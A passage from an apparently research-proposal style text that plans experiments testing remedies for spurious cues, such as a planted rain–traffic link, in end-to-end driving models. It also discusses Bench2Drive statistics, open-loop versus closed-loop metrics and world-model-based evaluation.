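4. hiding the car's speed and past motion
5. combinations of these remedies

Each model being compared should have the same number of original recordings, computing time and number of tuning attempts. The computing time should include the time spent generating images, because an hour spent simulating snow could instead be used to train a larger network.

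Each model would then drive with the rain link intact, absent and reversed. With 220 routes, as in Bench2Drive, and a success rate near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 9 points between two models, so the researchers would need paired routes and several training runs per remedy. They would also have to check the test software. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next target point, which could hide a steering error. The test routes should also be in new places, because *Driving on Memory* (2026) cautions that a model can score well on a benchmark through shortcuts that don't require seeing the current traffic.

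| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Changing the picture is enough | After weather changes by the game engine, the model drives equally well with the rain link intact and reversed, and relies no more on the billboard |
| Simulated weather needs to be more realistic | The engine's changes work in CARLA, and on real footage the benefit grows as the generator improves |
| Correcting features covers more false cues | The feature correction does best on the billboard and the unplanted cues, and loses its advantage with random prototypes |
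| The car's own motion is the worse shortcut | Hiding speed and past motion improves driving more than either of the other remedies, even with the rain link reversed |

Some of these results could occur together. For example, hiding the car's motion might improve driving overall but also make the model rely more on rain, which would show only when the remedies are combined.

A company with enough real recordings could plant the false cue without simulating weather. It could choose training drives in which rain usually goes with close traffic, and keep the opposite cases for testing. Testing on recordings would be open-loop, so distance error would be a poor score. Wang and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop tests and found that progress along the route was the best single predictor of closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision measure had a correlation of only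 0.45, partly because nearly all the models already scored close to the maximum.

A world model might eventually allow closed-loop tests that look like real footage. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that such a test ranked six versions of a driving model in the same order as tests in real cars did for dangerous lane changes and late braking. Six versions of one company's model are a small sample, and the result doesn't show that the generated rain is free of traces of the generation process.

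In a last set of drives, the wet road should be slippery, giving the expert a real reason to slow down. The best remedy would remove the extra braking caused by the planted link and keep the braking needed on a slippery road. If models trained on edited images with copied labels ignored the rain, they would pass the earlier tests but slide into the car ahead in this one.
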